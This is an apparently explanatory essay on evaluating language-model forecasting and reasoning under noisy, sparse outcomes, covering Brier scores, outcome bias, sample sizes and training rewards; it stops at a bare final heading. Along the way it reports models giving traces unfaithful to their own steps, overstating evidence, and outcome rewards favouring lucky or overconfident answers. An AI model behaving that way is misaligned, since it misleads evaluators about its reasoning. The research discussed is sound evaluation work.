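# Evaluating reasoning quality when outcomes are noisy and ground truth is sparse

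## Why a good decision and a good result can come apart

Decision analysts distinguish the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. A decision is good if it makes sensible use of the information available at the time, but its result also depends on chance. A patient can die even though the surgeon recommended the right operation, and a gambler who bets the rent money on a horse can win.

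The distinction has become a practical problem for people who evaluate language models. Researchers and companies use these models to forecast events and choose investments, and they want to know which models reason well. Waiting to see what happens gives them only one result per question, and that result depends partly on luck and may come months later or never. A grader who goes by results alone will sometimes mark sound reasoning wrong and sometimes reward unsound reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

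### Two answers to one launch question

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question, set in December 2023, about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight before June 2024. It records the answer as Yes, on 14 March 2024.

Suppose an invented launch of the same kind has a 0.7 chance of success, given everything anyone could have found out in December. Lee and colleagues call this chance the hidden probability, and nobody ever observes it. People eventually observe the realised outcome, which a grader records as 1 if the rocket flew and 0 if it didn't.

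The hidden probability belongs to a date. Lee and colleagues show this with a launch that has a preliminary test in February. Let π be the chance that the test goes well, β the chance of final success after a good test, and α the chance after a bad one. Then in December

P(hidden) = (1 − π)α + πβ.

With π = 0.75, β = 0.8 and α = 0.4, this comes to 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. After the test, the chance is either 0.8 or 0.4, but 0.7 is still the right answer for someone asking in December.

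Two models answer that question. Model A looks up the company's record, notices that the test hasn't happened yet, considers what would follow from a good or bad test, and answers 0.7. Model B finds an enthusiastic press release, skips the history of delays, and answers 0.9. A model's reasoning trace is the text, searches and intermediate estimates it produces before its answer, and A's trace is clearly better. The rocket then flies, and B looks like the better forecaster because its answer was closer to 1. The same would happen in seven launches out of ten.

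A model can also do well without forecasting if it has already seen the answer. A model whose knowledge cut-off, the date its training data end, is in the summer of 2024 could recall the SpaceX flight. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric leakage and distinguishes it from feature leakage, where later information gets into the material a model works from, for instance through a search tool that returns an article from after the question date. Neither kind of leakage helps Models A and B.

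### Grading the answer and grading the reasoning

An outcome grade is a score computed from the answer and the realised outcome. For yes/no questions the usual choice is the Brier score. If f is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 0 or 1, then

Brier score = (f − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast made with 100% confidence scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

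The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out what would please the verification system than to analyse the weather, and so hedged. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave them no reason to. (The 1950 version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The version above is half of that.)

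Here is how the two models do on the launch.

| | Launch succeeds (chance 0.7) | Launch fails (chance 0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, answer 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Model B, answer 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The last column is a weighted average: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for A, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 for B. B scores better than A 70% of the time but worse on average, because it scores much worse the other 30% of the time.

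For an event with hidden probability p, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term, 0.21 here, comes from the uncertainty of the event and is the same for every forecaster. The second is the penalty for being off, and for B it is only 0.04. A forecast of 50% would have the same penalty, so B's hours of searching led to an expected score no better than that of a 50% guess. Because the gap in skill between A and B is small compared with the variation due to luck, it takes many resolved launches to tell them apart with any confidence.

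The formula also shows that the penalty is zero only when f = p, so the Brier score gives forecasters no reason to hedge. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this feature proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe, and as strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse.

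Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the grader uses the plain distance between f and o. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a distance of 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f = 0.7 − 0.4f, which is smallest when f is 1, so the best policy is to claim certainty. Plain accuracy, the share of questions where the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper either, as *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out. Answers of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.9 all earn the same mark. Properness concerns averages, so B can still beat A on the one launch that took place.

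The alternative is a process grade, which scores the reasoning trace itself. Human experts can do this, but traces are long and experts are expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a written rubric. *The Silent Judge* (2025) explains that LLM judges are appealing because they extend to new tasks without purpose-built metrics and their verdicts often correlate well with human preferences.

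One fault of judges listed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) is a tendency to overlook logical errors in the steps and check only whether the final result is correct. A judge with this fault grades the outcome rather than the reasoning. Xu and colleagues warn that the trace itself may be unfaithful even when it is coherent, because a model can produce a conclusion that its own earlier steps do not support.

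Developers also use grades to train models. In the common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times and each attempt receives a grade. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a model this way on 7,076 resolved questions, with eight attempts at each. In one version, the reward was the negative Brier score, with no reward for the reasoning itself.

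If A's and B's traces form one such group and the launch succeeds, the average Brier score is 0.05. B is 0.04 better than that and A is 0.04 worse, so the update makes B's careless trace more likely. If the launch fails, A is 0.16 better than the average. Weighted by the chances of success and failure, A's expected advantage is 0.3 × 0.16 − 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.02. Training therefore favours A's trace on average, even though it favours B's seven times in ten. That can still be enough to improve forecasts. On 965 questions kept out of training, Turtel and colleagues' Brier-trained model scored 0.165, compared with 0.186 for the untrained model.

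### Noise, sparsity and wrong answer keys

Reasoning is easier to grade by its results in mathematics and programming than in forecasting. A math problem has a fixed answer that anyone can reach by working carefully from the problem statement, and a programmer can run code against tests. Models sometimes reach the right answer through bad steps, but correct reasoning doesn't lose marks. A blind guess at a numerical answer also almost never succeeds, while a coin toss gets half of all yes/no forecasts right. Lee and colleagues count this among the special difficulties of training forecasters, since a model can more easily earn reward without learning to reason than it can in other tasks.

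Their other complaint about outcomes has two parts. Noise is the part of an outcome that no reasoning from the available information could have settled. Sparsity is a shortage of resolved cases similar enough to average over. Lee and colleagues illustrate both with a US presidential election. Early in a close race, no expert can know who will win, however clever the analysis. And the election comes round only once in four years, each time in a different setting, so past cases teach less than one would like. (Machine-learning researchers connect noise with "aleatoric" uncertainty and sparsity with "epistemic" uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.)

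Noise and sparse ground truth can occur separately. Rain is noisy, but the Weather Bureau team that tried out Brier's score made forecasts for six-hour periods, so new cases arrived quickly. Halley's comet returns only about once every 76 years, but astronomers can predict when. The launch has both problems. Noise makes a single outcome a poor guide, and sparsity leaves too few outcomes to average out the noise. After a thousand comparable launches, about 700 would have succeeded, and everyone could see that 0.7 was a better answer than 0.9. A new rocket might have only four launches, with hardware changes between them. A grader can add other companies' rockets to the sample, but their hidden probability of success may be different.

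A wrong answer key is a different problem from noise or sparsity. If a clerk records the successful flight as a failure, someone can check what happened and correct the record. Such mistakes do occur in forecasting data. Lee and colleagues note that a language model asked about events that have already resolved may still get some of them wrong if its search or fact-checking is poor. With noise, the label is true, and checking again would only confirm that the rocket flew. The labels may also all be true when ground truth is sparse, but there are too few of them.

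Careful checking corrects a bad answer key but doesn't reduce the effect of luck. Collecting more comparable cases averages out luck, but the results will still be biased if the key errs consistently in one direction.

### Outcome bias in human judges

Evidence on human judges suggests that people shown A's and B's traces side by side might not always prefer A's, the better one, if they knew what the rocket did. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on how people rate decisions once they know the result.

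In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each participant saw two versions of this case, spaced apart in the questionnaire and identical except that the man lived in one and died in the other. Participants were instructed to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it.

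The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 of a point higher after a success. The experimenters asked the last eight participants afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias. Four were sure they had ignored the outcome, though all four had rated the successes higher.

People judging medical cases might suspect that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

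In the fifth experiment, the loser had made the better choice. A student draws a card from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition, where red wins $20, and then switches to an ordinary deck that is half red. Switching is a mistake after a win, because a red card is evidence that the mystery deck is rich in red, but it is correct after a loss. Yet of 29 people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. Of 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

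Baron and Hershey offer several explanations without settling on one. Bad results often come from bad decisions, so judging by results is a decent rule of thumb, and people may apply it even when they already have all the relevant facts. Knowing the result may also draw attention to one side of the argument, so that a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk of death seem more important. The evidence for this was mixed. The second experiment found support for it in physicians' decisions to operate, but not in patients' decisions or decisions about diagnostic tests. Some people also seem to treat luck as a trait, such as the participant who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

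Outcome bias is different from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate after the fact how likely an event had looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey limited hindsight bias as far as they could by stating the probabilities. In ordinary life the two biases can combine. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites reports of hindsight-like shifts in language models.

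Outcomes are still relevant. A judge who doesn't know what the physician knew can reasonably take a death as a hint that the risk was higher than usual, and anyone can learn something about the true odds from the outcomes of many similar cases. The error is to count the result again when the judge already knows what the decision-maker knew. A grader who sees only the answer 0.9 has some reason to lower model B's mark after a failed launch, but much less reason after reading the trace and the December evidence.

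The sample was only twenty undergraduates, but the finding has held up. The strongest replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), preregistered its hypotheses and gave the bypass case to 692 people online. This time each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two or remember an earlier answer. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports a similar difference, 0.73, among 409 people.

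Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario, and no group rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell from their data whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it. Unlike the original undergraduates, most of their participants thought the outcome should count. The 44 who said it should not still rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher, but that estimate is rough because the group was so small (the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08).

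Language models can make a related mistake when they learn from their own experience. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 invented office tasks, each with a reliable tool and a less reliable one, and had models write a lesson after a run in which the reliable tool failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with access to the full record of both tools. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the less reliable tool an average of 11.6% of the time with that lesson in memory, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much smaller when the record included an explicit statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure might fairly suggest a fault, so some of those choices may have been reasonable caution. Five of the 11 models showed little or no effect.

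## What a single outcome can tell a grader

Some of the models in Nakayashiki's experiment gave too much weight to one unlucky run. Arithmetic can partly determine how much weight one result should get, and the launch question is simple enough to work through in full.

### Luck and error in the Brier score

The formula for the expected Brier score is quick to derive. Write p for the hidden probability and q for the forecast. The score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise, so on average it is

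p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) calls the first term "irreducible randomness". It is largest at even odds, where it equals 0.25, and is zero only when the event is certain or impossible. Better reasoning can reduce only the second term, which is the forecaster's own error.

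Raw scores are hard to interpret without knowing how uncertain the questions were. A forecaster who knew every hidden probability would still average 0.21 on launches with a 70% chance of success, but only 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical benchmark in which half the questions have even odds and half are about events with a 5% chance. A model that predicts every rare event correctly but has no insight into the even-odds questions scores about 0.125. A model that has no insight into the rare events but averages 0.15 on the even-odds questions scores about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better.

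Nobody can compute the luck and error parts for a single question, because nobody observes p. With many questions, a grader can get at something similar by grouping together forecasts of about the same probability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out the standard version, which dates from 1973:

average Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of all events that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecast in each group and the share of that group's events that happened. Statisticians usually call this term "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and ō, so it measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones.

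Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 50 questions, of which 40 resolve Yes, and 0.3 to another 50, of which 10 resolve Yes. Half of the 100 questions resolve Yes, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's forecast is 0.1 away from its share of Yes outcomes, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Those shares, 0.8 and 0.2, are each 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.5, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The average Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17.

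Good calibration alone is not worth much. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and a question about each one, asking whether he will be elected. A forecaster who gives everyone a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful, and has the better Brier score (about 0.0085, compared with 0.0099).

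The groups also have to be large. If ten launches each have a hidden 0.7 probability of success, the share that succeed has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so even a perfect forecaster will usually look somewhat miscalibrated.

### How many launches separate A from B

Model A beats Model B by 0.04 on average, but on any single launch B is either 0.08 ahead, with probability 0.7, or 0.32 behind, with probability 0.3. Those two results are 0.40 apart, so their standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18, which is more than four times the advantage the grader is trying to measure.

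Averaging over n independent launches shrinks the standard deviation to 0.18/√n. A common standard for a reliable comparison is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the grader would announce a difference only 5% of the time if there were none, and would find the real one 80% of the time. To meet it, the true advantage has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations away from zero:

n = (2.8 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 165.

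A company that launched one rocket a week would need more than three years to supply the data.

For any two forecasts q_A and q_B, the quantities are

- average gap: δ = (q_B − p)² − (q_A − p)²
- variance per question: σ² = 4p(1 − p)(q_A − q_B)²
- questions needed: n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² σ²/δ²

where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the standard above. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the same gap and variance, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general sample-size formula for language model tests. When A states the hidden probability exactly, the result simplifies to n = 31.4 × p(1 − p)/(q_B − p)². Halving B's error therefore quadruples the number of questions. If B had said 0.8 instead of 0.9, the grader would need about 660 launches.

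Ranking the two models correctly is easier than establishing the difference with confidence. B stays ahead of A only if more than 80% of the launches succeed, since 0.8 is halfway between their forecasts. The chance of that is 15% after ten launches, with a 23% chance of a tie, and about 1% after 100 launches. But B is a poor forecaster, and it takes more outcomes to rank forecasters who are closer in skill. In MacKay's example of even-odds events, a forecaster who is always off by 0.1 still beats someone who knows the true probabilities 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. In Aldous's simulations of 100 questions with varied probabilities, a forecaster with a typical error of 0.10 beat one with a typical error of 0.15 only 78% of the time.

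The formula requires p, which the grader doesn't know, but 4p(1 − p) is at most 1. MacKay uses this bound to derive a rule of thumb that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, their average scores should differ by more than 0.02 before the ranking is taken seriously. MacKay won the York mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament, over 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

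The differences that matter between good forecasters are often this small. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions an AI agent needs to show that it is better than a prediction market, assuming even-odds events and forecasts that typically differ from the market price by 0.15. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392. Their test is one-sided, checking only for an improvement over the market. With the two-sided test used for the launches, detecting the 0.02 advantage would take about 440 questions.

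### One success as evidence of sound reasoning

Sometimes a grader has only a right or wrong answer: the model said the share price would rise, and it did or it didn't. Suppose sound reasoning gets such questions right 70% of the time and unsound reasoning 55%, and that the grader initially considers each equally likely. After one right answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | right) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.55) = 0.56.

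So one right answer raises the probability that the reasoning was sound from 50% to 56%, and one wrong answer lowers it from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45) = 40%. On a maths problem that sound reasoning solves 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 5% of the time, one right answer raises that probability from 50% to 95%.

If the model is sound, it would take about 62 questions on the share prices to reach a 95% probability that it is. This is easiest to work out in log odds, which start at zero. Each right answer adds ln(0.70/0.55) = 0.241 and each wrong answer subtracts ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.405, so the average change per question for a sound model is 0.7 × 0.241 − 0.3 × 0.405, or about 0.047. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.94, which is about 62 times 0.047.

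That is only an average. After 62 questions, there is still roughly a 9% chance that bad luck will lead the grader to think a sound model is probably unsound. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the grader knows both success rates and that the model reasons equally well throughout. A long record is evidence of how the model generally reasons. To judge whether a particular trace was sound, the grader still has only that trace's one outcome and whatever the record suggests.

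### Ways to reduce the noise

The figure of 165 launches assumed that A and B forecast the same ones. If they forecast different launches, A might get the unlucky ones. The variances of their scores, 0.034 and 0.134, then add up to 0.168. This is five times the paired variance, so the grader needs about 825 launches for each model.

Pairing works because both models share most of the luck, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. The gain is usually smaller than in this example, where every question has the same probability and neither model's answer ever varies. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark were too few to separate four of the nine neighbouring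 pairs in its top ten to the 80% standard.

When two models have answered different questions, a grader can compare each model with a crowd forecast instead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the agent's Brier score from the score that the market price would have earned. If the price was 0.6 on every launch, this reduces the number of launches needed for A and B from 825 each to about 412. It doesn't reduce the number needed when the models answered the same questions, because the market's score cancels when the grader subtracts one model's result from the other's, but it still makes the results easier to interpret. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring a model's edge over the crowd because a model can find the crowd's forecast online and copy it. A model that copies the price always gets exactly zero on Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's measure, so luck can't make it look skilful.

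The grader can also ask each model the same question several times. Language models' answers usually vary, which adds variation to their scores. Suppose A answers 0.6 or 0.8 at random instead of always 0.7, and B answers 0.8 or 1.0 instead of always 0.9. With one answer per question, the grader then needs about 255 launches instead of 165. Averaging the scores of five answers per question reduces that to about 183. With a thousand answers per question, the number is back to 165, and more answers can't reduce it further.

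### Noise from the model, the questions and the world

What remains after a thousand answers is the rocket. All thousand get their score from the same flight, and if it fails, it fails for every one of them. Averaging the forecasts themselves into one has the same limit. If single answers vary around q with variance s², the average of K answers has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + s²/K.

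More answers make s²/K smaller, which can be a real improvement in the forecast, but they leave p(1 − p) untouched.

For a paired comparison, the variance per question has a part for each source of noise:

variance from the choice of questions + average of 4p(1 − p)(q_A − q_B)² + sampling variance/K.

The choice of questions matters because A may be much better than B on some topics and worse on others, so a different set would give a different average. The second part is luck in the world. If history ran again, the same forecasts on the same 500 questions would get different scores. Asking more independent questions reduces all three parts, but repeating the same questions reduces only the third.

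Researchers have measured the model's own sampling noise quite well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on tests with checkable answers, and found that sampling usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On one of these tests, HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a grader who scores models separately with one answer per problem needs a difference of 11 percentage points for significance at the 5% level. Pairing the scores by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also sampling repeatedly lowers it to between 2 and 4. Training adds noise too. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 versions of a small model saved near the end of its training, and the versions' scores on a science test spanned 1.7 points.

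Those large gains from repeated sampling may not carry over to forecasting. A program that passes its tests today will normally pass them tomorrow, so chance events in the world had essentially no effect on Wang's figures.

The closest measurement for forecasting comes from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), which ran 12 versions of a forecasting system five times each on 400 questions. Differences between questions explained 62.2% of the variance in scores, and differences between versions explained 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% combined the randomness of individual runs with the tendency of some versions to do better on particular questions.

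These figures can't separate out the luck in how events turned out, because each event happened only once. If a launch with a 0.7 chance of success fails, all 12 versions score badly on it and the analysis counts it as a hard question. If some versions were more confident of success than others, they score worse, and that difference is counted in the remaining 35.1%. So the 62.2% is not a measure of how difficult the questions were to reason about.

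Separating luck from difficulty is possible only when somebody knows the hidden probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore simulates two cases. In one, the model learns from the probability itself, and in the other it learns only from what happened in a single history, as it would with real events. Luck in that single history also weakens any correlation between the quality of reasoning and its results.

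### Many questions about one election

The calculations so far have assumed independent questions. Forecasting benchmarks often break this assumption badly, because one event can decide many answers.

Paleka and colleagues use the 2024 US presidential election as an example. In September 2024, whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025 depended heavily on who won, as did the answers to many other questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 such questions, each with a 90% chance of Yes if the Republican wins and 10% if the Democrat does, and the race is even. An honest forecaster says 0.5 on all of them and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who assumes a Republican victory says 0.9 on all of them and scores about 0.09 if the Republican wins and 0.73 if not, or 0.41 on average. The second forecaster is much worse but gets a much better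 score half the time, and adding another thousand questions about the same election would not change this.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 165 questions in 15 groups of 11, with a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 4, so the grader has the equivalent of about 41 questions, and would need 660 to get back to 165. With a correlation of 1, the grader has only as many observations as there are groups.

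Grouping also matters in ordinary benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times larger, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject, the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs in the top ten rose from four to six.

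Some forecasting questions are less independent than they look. Murphy's set includes temperature questions for 29 French weather stations, whose daily temperatures have an average correlation of 0.93. Part of that correlation presumably comes from the seasons, which a forecaster can predict, so the forecasting errors are probably less correlated. But a warm week in France will still push many of the answers the same way. Questions that cover overlapping periods are dependent in a similar way.

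Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, changing both the date from which they forecast and the dates of the events. If only the event dates changed, the same election could be undecided in every test. Changing both makes it harder for a forecaster to do well in every test by gambling on one result.

### Picking the best of many

Evaluators usually rank many models and pay most attention to the winner. The more models they rank, the more likely it is that one has been very lucky.

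Suppose 20 agents have no real advantage over a prediction market, but each differs from the market price by about 0.15 on even-odds questions. After 100 questions, each agent's measured advantage has a standard deviation of 0.015. If their luck is independent, the best of the 20 will on average appear to beat the market by about 0.028. That is more than the 0.02 real advantage that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider plausible for a well-calibrated agent.

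Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won.

The best contestants in a forecasting contest all give nearly the same forecasts, so their scores are nearly the same. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores vary much more, and there are so many of them that a few will happen to err in the right direction on most questions. If every event has even odds, a perfect forecaster's total is always exactly 25, where lower is better. Someone who randomly says 0.3 or 0.7 has an expected total of 29, with a standard deviation of 1.83. Among hundreds of contestants like that, one or two may well score three standard deviations better than expected, and Aldous estimates a winning total of about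 23.

The result depends on some very accurate forecasters taking part. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 0.15 and 0.45, more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, although less reliably than one might expect. The simulation also gives each contestant independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. Language models probably share errors too, because their training is so similar. Shared errors make a lucky outlier less likely, so the effect may be weaker among real models.

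Contestants can also choose to rely on luck. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They don't know whether language models do anything similar. But a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer may unintentionally select an overconfident one.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. If a grader makes 20 comparisons and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the simplest correction is to test each comparison at the 0.25% level, which raises the requirement for A and B from 165 launches to about 314. Another remedy is to score the winner again on new questions, where its earlier luck no longer helps. Aldous cites research that did this with people, picking out the top performers in a large forecasting tournament each year and finding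 that they remained highly accurate over hundreds of later questions.

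## How outcome grading rewards lucky guesses

An evaluator who suspects a tournament winner was lucky can score it again on new questions. Luck does more lasting harm in training, because each grade changes the model that answers the next question. The amount of harm depends on how many right answers come from bad reasoning, and on whether there are enough other outcomes to outweigh the lucky ones.

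### How often right answers come from flawed reasoning

In the share-price example, sound reasoning gave the right answer 70% of the time and unsound reasoning 55%. If a grader collects 1,000 such traces and half of them are sound, the average result is:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 350 | 150 |
| Unsound reasoning | 275 | 225 |

The 275 right answers from unsound reasoning are lucky guesses, and outcome grading gives them the same mark as the 350 from sound reasoning. Lucky guesses make up 44% of the right answers, and 40% of the wrong answers come from sound reasoning. With the maths problem's success rates, 95% for sound reasoning and 5% for unsound, both shares would be 5%.

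Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, describe a forecast that could easily have become a lucky guess. An agent had to estimate the chance that Airbnb's shares would reach $188 in a particular week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and answered 0.98. Then it found a rule that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its answer in stages to 0.45. The question resolved No. If it had resolved Yes, the answer based on the misreading would have earned a Brier score of 0.0004, better than the 0.30 for the more careful answer.

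Chai and colleagues audited 150 traces from leading agents on 30 questions that were still open on Polymarket, a prediction market, and verified the errors by hand. The agents overstated evidence, changed their probabilities without enough support, and treated forecasting as a search for an existing answer. They picked the right outcome about as often in traces with errors as in traces without them.

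Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal errors in the process at all, but 150 traces are too few to establish that. Suppose half the traces had errors, and the true success rates were 55% with errors and 70% without. A standard test on 150 independent traces would miss that difference about half the time, and these traces weren't independent, because each question had about five. Measuring accuracy also doesn't detect overstatement, because a probability of 0.9 gets the same mark as one of 0.7.

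Outcomes are more informative when a careful agent could have found the answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, a 2026 study, examines errors in the traces of agents that answer difficult questions by searching for information. At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the failed traces and 36.9% of the successful ones. A wrong answer therefore almost always meant the agent had made a mistake, which is far from true in forecasting. If the annotators knew which traces had failed, though, outcome bias may have made them look harder for errors there. A right answer was weaker evidence of sound reasoning, since some agents recovered from their mistakes and others reached the right answer despite an unsupported step.

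The largest count of right answers with flawed reasoning comes from a study of small models. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school maths problems, science questions, and questions that require combining facts from several sources. Three LLM judges scored each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and Advani called a trace flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8. By that standard, between 50% and 69% of right answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. On single tasks, the share ranged from 44% to 84%.

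In one of Advani's examples, a model has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16. The second mistake cancels the first, so the answer is right.

The 0.8 threshold doesn't justify Advani's description of all these traces as fundamentally flawed. A two-step trace fails if one step is partly wrong, because its average score is 0.75, while a ten-step trace can pass with two completely wrong steps. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as a compromise between missing flaws and raising false alarms.

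A second study suggests that the share of right answers found to have flawed reasoning depends heavily on how the reasoning is assessed. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, had an LLM judge whether the thought process behind each right answer was correct as a whole. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it rejected the reasoning behind about 10% of right answers to school maths problems. Advani's figure was 59% for a Llama 3 model of the same size on problems from the same collection.

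The two studies used different methods. Schumann and Riezler turned the problems into multiple-choice questions and left out those where the most common answer appeared in fewer than 6 of the model's 32 attempts. Their judge also saw the correct answer, which may have made it lenient, although they checked its verdicts against human ones. In both studies, small models often gave right answers with bad reasoning, but the shares reported shouldn't be applied to larger models or to forecasting.

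### Sound reasoning behind wrong answers

The opposite case, sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, is harder to count because someone has to certify that the reasoning was sound. In Chai and colleagues' audit, traces without detected errors were right no more often than the rest, so some of them must have been wrong. They also scored market prices on 126 Polymarket questions. The market was more accurate than every agent they tested, yet it gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance on 23 of them.

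Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, provide indirect evidence from the sources that agents cite. They gave agents questions that had already resolved, a simulated date, and only articles published before that date. They then checked what share of the cited sources also appeared in a reference collection assembled once the outcome was known. Agents with a search tool cited almost equally relevant sources whether their forecasts were right or wrong, with shares of 63.7% and 61.5% respectively.

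When the agents also had to draw a graph of causes and effects, the gap was much wider, at 62.6% compared with 48.0%. It isn't clear why. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sometimes cited more relevant sources in its wrong forecasts than in its right ones, though the samples for single models were small.

Sound reasoning takes more than relevant sources, since an agent can read the right articles and draw the wrong conclusion. The reference collection also depends on hindsight. An agent that studied a serious risk that never materialised may lose marks because the articles about that risk turned out not to matter. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their references are approximate, so their figures probably understate how often wrong forecasts have good support.

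### One training step

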